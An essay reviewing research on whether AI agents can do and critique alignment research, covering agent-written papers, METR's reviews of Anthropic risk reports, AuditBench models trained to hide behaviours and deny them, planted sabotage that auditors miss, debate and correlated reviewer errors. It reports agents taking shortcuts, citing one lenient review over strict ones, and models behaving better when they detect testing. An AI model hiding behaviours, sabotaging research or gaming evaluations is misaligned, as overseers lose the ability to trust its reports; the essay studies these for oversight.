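In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that have no score to improve. They gave the questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, one for each submission. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. Members of the original teams then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. One paper was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt,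 which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar inputs.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the experts gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Each paper got only one set of scores, from people who knew that an AI had written it and who had already answered the question in their own way. Still, the verdicts are probably right, because rejections at NeurIPS are more stable than acceptances and neither paper was near the borderline.

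The second agent's main error is worrying for alignment. It tried a few ways of using the model's internal signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, the expert who reviewed this paper, called this "a huge leap". An agent that looked for signs of scheming in the same way might try six tests, find no signs, and report that none exist.

Bowkis and colleagues fear undetected errors, and Nguyen caught this one. But he had spent months on the same question, which few reviewers of automated research will have done. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design partly because they consider ordinary peer review too noisy for the purpose, and they cite the NeurIPS experiments as a reason.

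AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems. The agents could send drafts to another AI for review, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a hint that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. But they say they can't tell how accurate the reviewer was, because both papers were bad and it may reject everything.

The reviews also didn't help much. They listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents needed a new approach, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. If agents in an automated research program can choose which review to believe, a single lenient review can lead them to disregard several strict ones.

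### How much do alignment researchers agree?

There is very little direct evidence. No alignment workshop or funder of alignment research appears to have published how often its reviewers agree, and nobody seems to have run a consistency experiment on alignment papers. The figures from NeurIPS and ICLR cover some alignment papers, but those papers may be easier or harder to judge than the rest.

Kirgis and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence. Before the experiment, they asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy to predict how the agents would do. The predictions varied a lot, and the median estimate was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Nearly everyone expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors, which didn't happen. Afterwards, Kirgis and their coauthors still disagreed about whether the failures came from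 a lack of creativity, poor judgment or getting locked into an early idea. But the sample was very small, and forecasting an agent's performance differs from evaluating a finished study.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers on benchmarks, but they don't report asking the researchers to rate one another's proposals. Such ratings would have been much better data, because they would have shown how much the researchers agreed and whether their shared opinion predicted which ideas worked.

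Outsiders could also start with ICLR's public reviews. With two first-round scores for each of 400 alignment papers, they could estimate the correlation between reviewers to within about 0.1 and see whether agreement on alignment papers is unusual. But the automation plan depends on whether reviewers agree about how much a result should change anyone's confidence that a particular AI is safe, and ICLR scores don't measure that.

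### The same conclusion for different reasons

The nearest thing to a second committee for that question is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models, and METR reviewed the part about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so a comparison of the verdicts alone would show perfect agreement.

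But they reached that conclusion mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capability will no longer support the conclusion as models improve, while successful alignment might carry over to the next model. Two evaluators who agree today for these different reasons could therefore disagree completely in a year, and no one could predict that from their matching verdicts alone.

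Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also shows how much such a document depends on combining evidence. One of its central claims is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned in most situations without Anthropic having discovered it. Four lines of argument support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Based on two of these, the report calls the problem "unlikely", and based on the other two, "somewhat unlikely". How much stronger the four arguments are together depends on whether they could all fail at once. If models often realise that they are being tested and behave better as a result, the tests of the current models are weaker evidence, and the experience with earlier models probably is too. The report lists this awareness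 among its limitations.

Evaluators can disagree about a test even when they agree about its result. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, published in March, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, or how likely it was to detect a problem if there was one. Suppose the chance of serious misalignment is 10% before the test, and the test never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 1.1% if the test catches 90% of misaligned models, but only to 5.3% if it catches half of them. The clean result can't show which evaluator is right about the sensitivity.

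More access doesn't necessarily settle such questions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

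Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its assessment of research acceleration. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review of misalignment, although it made no redactions to it.

A position paper at ICML 2026, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to automating alignment research. It criticises the idea that alignment progress will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable, so that most of the work could happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. On this view, the plan depends on building institutions that can use the research. This doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues, since a well-run institution can still share a mistaken assumption. But the METR reviews suggest that structural barriers are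 part of the problem. Anthropic's report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, and even a much better AI reviewer could not tell the public whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

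## How could an AI critic of alignment research be tested before it is trusted?

Nobody can look up whether a very capable AI is safe to deploy, so evaluators have to test an AI reviewer on related questions that somebody can already answer or soon will be able to. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that the model can't have read about, and questions that experts can answer but non-experts can't. Evaluators can also plant flaws in research, ask several panels of experts about the same work, or check whether different AI reviewers miss the same things.

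### Finished research with hidden results

In the simplest version, the evaluator takes alignment studies published after the model's training data ends, removes the results, and asks the AI reviewer whether each experiment will support its hypothesis. Bowkis and colleagues also propose a harder version, in which an AI gets the notes, meeting records and code from partway through a finished project and has to continue the work. The evaluator then compares its progress with people's progress.

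*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) includes a small test of the first kind. Before each of six experiments, ten AI models and three or four researchers, including the one running the experiment, predicted the answers to its main questions. Both groups were often wrong, and six experiments are far too few to show which predicted better.

In a larger test from ordinary machine learning, Bansal and colleagues had AI models predict the effects of 269 proposed changes. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variance in outcomes for a task about toxic comments, but only 39% for one about dog breeds. So an AI reviewer that does well on one set of alignment studies could do much worse on another topic.

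This kind of test assumes that the published results are right. It also covers only part of a reviewer's job, because an AI could predict every model's score on an honesty test without knowing whether the test measures honesty. Cases are also scarce, because few alignment studies will have appeared since a new model's training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, which would provide more cases but, as with citations, would test only the older models.

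### Flaws planted in research plans

An evaluator who plants flaws in research knows what a critic should find, and can choose flaws that affect what an experiment shows. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Tampered ML* (2026), partly to find out whether AI could help automate alignment research. They had AI models turn experiments from highly rated machine-learning papers into proposals of about 1,000 words, then make a second version of each with one serious flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. The flaw might be tuning one method more carefully than its rival, or using a metric that doesn't match the claim.

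The models under test saw both versions and had to pick the sounder one. Over 1,858 pairs, Claude Opus 5 picked the original in both presentation orders 77.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The highest achievable score is probably below 100%, because Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 14% of the pairs have no clear flaw, based on a sample checked by people with graduate training. A perfect reviewer that got half of those right by luck would score 93%.

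But a real reviewer doesn't have a clean copy to compare against. When the models scored each proposal separately, the best model scored the original above the flawed version in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores are normally distributed, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 20% of the sound proposals would catch about 44% of the flawed ones.

The models often identified a flaw but then treated it as acceptable. One model criticised a proposal for leaving failures out of a win rate, but praised the same choice when the order of the two versions was reversed. Others preferred the flawed version because it gave more detail or followed common practice. An evaluator who checked only whether a review mentioned the flaw would give these reviews too much credit.

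Bowkis and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which one team uses an AI to hide errors in a whole collection of papers and another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage* ran a similar test on complete records of AI safety projects, and people with AI help mostly missed the planted problems. These tests can only include flaws that a person or an AI has thought of.

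### Models with a known hidden defect

An evaluator can also plant the defect in a model instead of a paper. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with its best tool, which had another AI write many different texts for the tested model to continue.

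*AuditBench* tests an auditor that examines a model, while a reviewer examines somebody else's research. An evaluator could easily connect the two by giving the AI reviewer several audit reports on the same model, some with wrong conclusions, and seeing whether it can tell which ones to believe. The benchmark would need some changes first. It counts one correct guess out of ten as a success, and all 56 models have a defect, so the success rate doesn't measure false alarms.

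The idea of scoring audits this way comes from *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025). Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, complains that people who design model architectures know what counts as progress and alignment researchers mostly don't. He proposes that alignment auditing researchers build tools that raise an AI agent's success rate on a standard set of test models. He adds that this rate has the form of a progress metric but was not yet ready to use as one, because only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits existed at the time. That model had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, though he thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3 months.

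Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that great science produces new concepts that nobody can score in advance, and that a bad metric is worse than none. Marks agreed about bad metrics but replied that Ngo hadn't shown this one to be bad. Fabien Roger thought the hard part was building good test models. He expected most auditing techniques to work either nearly always or almost never on a given model, so small changes in the average success rate would mean little.

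The *AuditBench* results are more mixed than Roger expected. With ordinary conversation, the agent identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in 17. With summaries from a different auditing tool, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Each figure covers four models, so some of the middling ones could combine models on which the agent nearly always succeeded with models on which it nearly always failed.

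Ryan Greenblatt's objection seems more serious. He worries that the test models will be unlike the misaligned AIs that matter most, because current AIs are bad at concealing secret aims. *AuditBench* partly supports him. Its best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. If the way researchers plant a defect matters this much, a high score may not carry over to defects that arise by themselves. Marks suggests adding problems that developers discovered only after release, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

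### Can AI help people judge what they can't check?

Experts may one day have to judge research by AI systems that know more than they do. Evaluators can imitate this situation by giving non-experts a question that experts can already answer and seeing whether an AI's help leads the non-experts to the right answer.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate, a method in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Each question had two possible answers and was about a little-known scientific or technological development. Human judges chose the correct answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

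This is some evidence that debate helps, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. The percentages suggest that there were 92 judges, which would give a 95% interval of 47% to 67%. The single adviser was also unusually bad, because Carro and colleagues had it defend each answer equally often. An AI reviewer that was usually right would be more useful than this adviser, even without a debate.

Debate had inconsistent effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, AI judges that imitated people with particular beliefs were 78.5% accurate with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

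The kind of help an AI gives people also affects how accurately they judge. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. When a majority vote of people decided the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% if those people could also see the evidence the AI had found. But when they saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

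That success may be hard to repeat on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined human and AI answers to a much wider range of questions, but this raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached only about 78%. Showing people the AI's two best answers helped mostly when one of them was correct. Breaking questions into smaller parts helped with some tasks, such as understanding long texts, but not with detecting deception, which is much closer to alignment.

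A test of an AI reviewer should include many papers that the AI reviews incorrectly, and report human accuracy on those separately. If people do better only when the AI is right, they may just be copying it.

Even a very good result would depend on an analogy between a non-expert judging a chemistry question and an alignment researcher judging a superhuman AI's argument. The two are in similar positions, but in the chemistry case an expert can say afterwards who was right.

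### Several panels and their disagreements

Some questions have no answer that experts can confirm, such as how much a study should lower our estimate of the probability that a model is scheming. For these, the evaluator can have several panels judge the same work independently and report how much the panels disagree. The panels need to be fairly large. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, as in ICLR's first round, the average scores of two five-person panels would correlate at only about 0.56.

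*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) illustrates how noisy such judgments can be. Fifty people with graduate training compared ten pairs of reports written by automated research systems, with five people assigned to each pair. Two people judging the same pair agreed on which report was better 58% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with a person 68% of the time.

By the formula used earlier for the NeurIPS committees, 58% agreement means that each person picks the report favoured by the group's shared opinion 70% of the time. A judge that always picked that report would therefore agree with a person 70% of the time. The AI judge's 68% was close to this maximum, but with only ten pairs, its 95% interval is 54% to 80%.

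Panels can show whether an AI reviewer's judgment falls within the range of expert opinion, but not whether the experts are right. Recruiting one panel from people who favour a research approach and another from its critics would at least reveal some assumptions that two random panels might share. Where those panels disagree, the answer key should be a range, and the evaluator shouldn't mark the AI wrong for any judgment within it.

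### Do different AI reviewers miss the same flaws?

A developer might hope to make up for one AI reviewer's blind spots by adding others. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how well this works with nine models from seven companies. The models judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of two judges have an average correlation of φ, then k judges are worth about

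k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could never bring this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 sentences, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Some of these sentences were ambiguous, so some of the 29 may not be real errors. Judging sentences is also a much simpler task than reviewing research.

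Suppose two AI reviewers of alignment papers each miss 30% of planted flaws. If they miss them independently, 9% of the flaws will get past both. With Kohli's correlation, 17% will. The evaluator should also test whether people miss the same flaws as the AI reviewers, because a human check adds little if they do.

Choosing better or more varied models may not prevent correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

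Testing an AI critic requires papers with known flaws, because agreement alone can't reveal a shared mistake. Checking whether a model contradicts itself can reveal some errors, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this check misses a shared error if the models are consistent about it.

### A test with 100 papers

Suppose that an evaluator takes 100 alignment papers and plants a serious flaw in 50 of them. Each paper gets three verdicts on whether it has a serious flaw: one from an expert, one from the AI, and one from another expert who also has the AI's review. The second expert has to be a different person, because the first has already read the paper. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, with 95% intervals in brackets):

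| Reviewer | Flaws found, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 50 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 25, or 50% (37–63%) | 5, or 10% (4–21%) | 70% (60–78%) |
| AI alone | 35, or 70% (56–81%) | 10, or 20% (11–33%) | 75% (66–82%) |
| Expert with AI | 40, or 80% (67–89%) | 8, or 16% (8–29%) | 82% (73–88%) |

The AI found ten more flaws than the experts, but this isn't quite enough to show that it is better at finding them. Both reviewed the same papers, so the comparison depends on the flaws that only one of them found. If the AI found 18 that the experts missed, and the experts found eight that the AI missed, luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

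The case for keeping the expert is even weaker. If the expert with AI help found seven flaws that the AI alone missed, but missed two that the AI alone found, the corresponding probability would be 18%.

If experts find half of the flaws and the AI finds flaws independently of them, this test has an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 27 percentage points. Detecting a lead of 10 points would take about 390 flawed papers, or 780 papers in all. At four hours per expert review, the experts would need 800 hours for this test and more than 6,000 for the larger one.

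The evaluator would also have to check each apparent false alarm, since some of the 50 supposedly sound papers may have real flaws. The comparison between the reviewers would also change if serious flaws were rarer. If one paper in ten had such a flaw, 28% of the AI's flags would be correct, compared with 36% of the expert's.

### Will success carry over to questions nobody can check?

The main objection to such tests is that an AI reviewer may do well on checkable cases and badly on the ones that matter, which nobody can score. Skills and methods sometimes fail to carry over even between tasks that people can score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents' best method closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two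 of the researchers had closed 23% in a week by tuning existing methods. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough.

The agents also found shortcuts. For example, they learned that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct. An AI reviewer trained on planted flaws might similarly learn to recognise edited text.

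Evaluators could narrow the gap by testing the AI on harder and harder cases. They could start with flaws that any researcher can confirm, move on to ones that only specialists can confirm, and then ask for a conclusion from several studies that share an assumption. At each new stage, they would predict the AI's score from its earlier scores before looking at the result. If the AI found 90%, 80% and 70% of the flaws at the first three stages, they might predict 60% at the fourth. A result of 30% would be a clear reason not to extrapolate further. For a hard case, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents forecast sets of related events. This would test whether the agents can combine evidence that isn't independent, and evaluators could eventually check the forecasts against what happened.

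This is a good reply, but the answer key tends to be less reliable for harder cases. In *Tampered ML*, human checkers confirmed the flaw in 93% of the sampled pairs that at least two of three leading models got right, but in only 66% of those that all three got wrong. In many of the unconfirmed cases, the checkers thought the altered design was a reasonable alternative. The hardest checkable cases will therefore include many where it's unclear whether the AI or the answer key is wrong.

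A model's successors may also be harder to supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments on four supervision games in which success rates fell as the supervised system became stronger. An evaluator would need to repeat the tests for each new system, and would still have to extrapolate from the hardest checkable cases to cases that nobody can check.

### What would each result justify?

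An AI reviewer needs the least evidence if it only suggests criticisms for people to check. A false criticism wastes some of their time, and a true one may be valuable even if the AI misses many others. The evaluator mainly needs to show that enough of the criticisms are right to be worth reading, and that people with the AI's review find more flaws than people without it. The 100-paper test could show this if the benefit is large. People would still have to avoid treating a short list of criticisms as evidence that a paper is sound.

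Using the AI to rank work for human attention requires evidence that its rankings are informative. They don't have to be very accurate when the aim is to choose promising experiments. Bansal and colleagues calculate, under a simple model, that the idea Claude Opus 5.5 ranked highest would on average achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea. Ranking papers by how likely they are to be flawed is riskier, because the papers ranked least likely to be flawed may never be read by a person. Experts should therefore read a random sample of those papers. If they read 100 and find no serious flaws, probably fewer than 3% of the low-ranked papers have one, or fewer than 6% if the experts notice only half of the flaws.

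Replacing human judgment takes far more evidence. Even if an AI reviewer found all 50 planted flaws, it could still be missing almost 6% of flaws of the same kind. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to find all of about 300 planted flaws. The evaluator would also need to show that the AI reviewer performs as well on harder cases, rarely raises false alarms and doesn't share blind spots with the system that wrote the research. An AI reviewer might meet this standard for narrow jobs, such as checking that an experiment's code calculates the metric the paper describes.

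None of the five tests could justify letting an AI reviewer decide whether a new system is safe to deploy. More modest uses of AI to supervise AI are still mostly experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading developer using methods such as debate in production. A developer could still let a serious objection from the AI reviewer delay deployment until people had investigated, while giving no weight to its approval.
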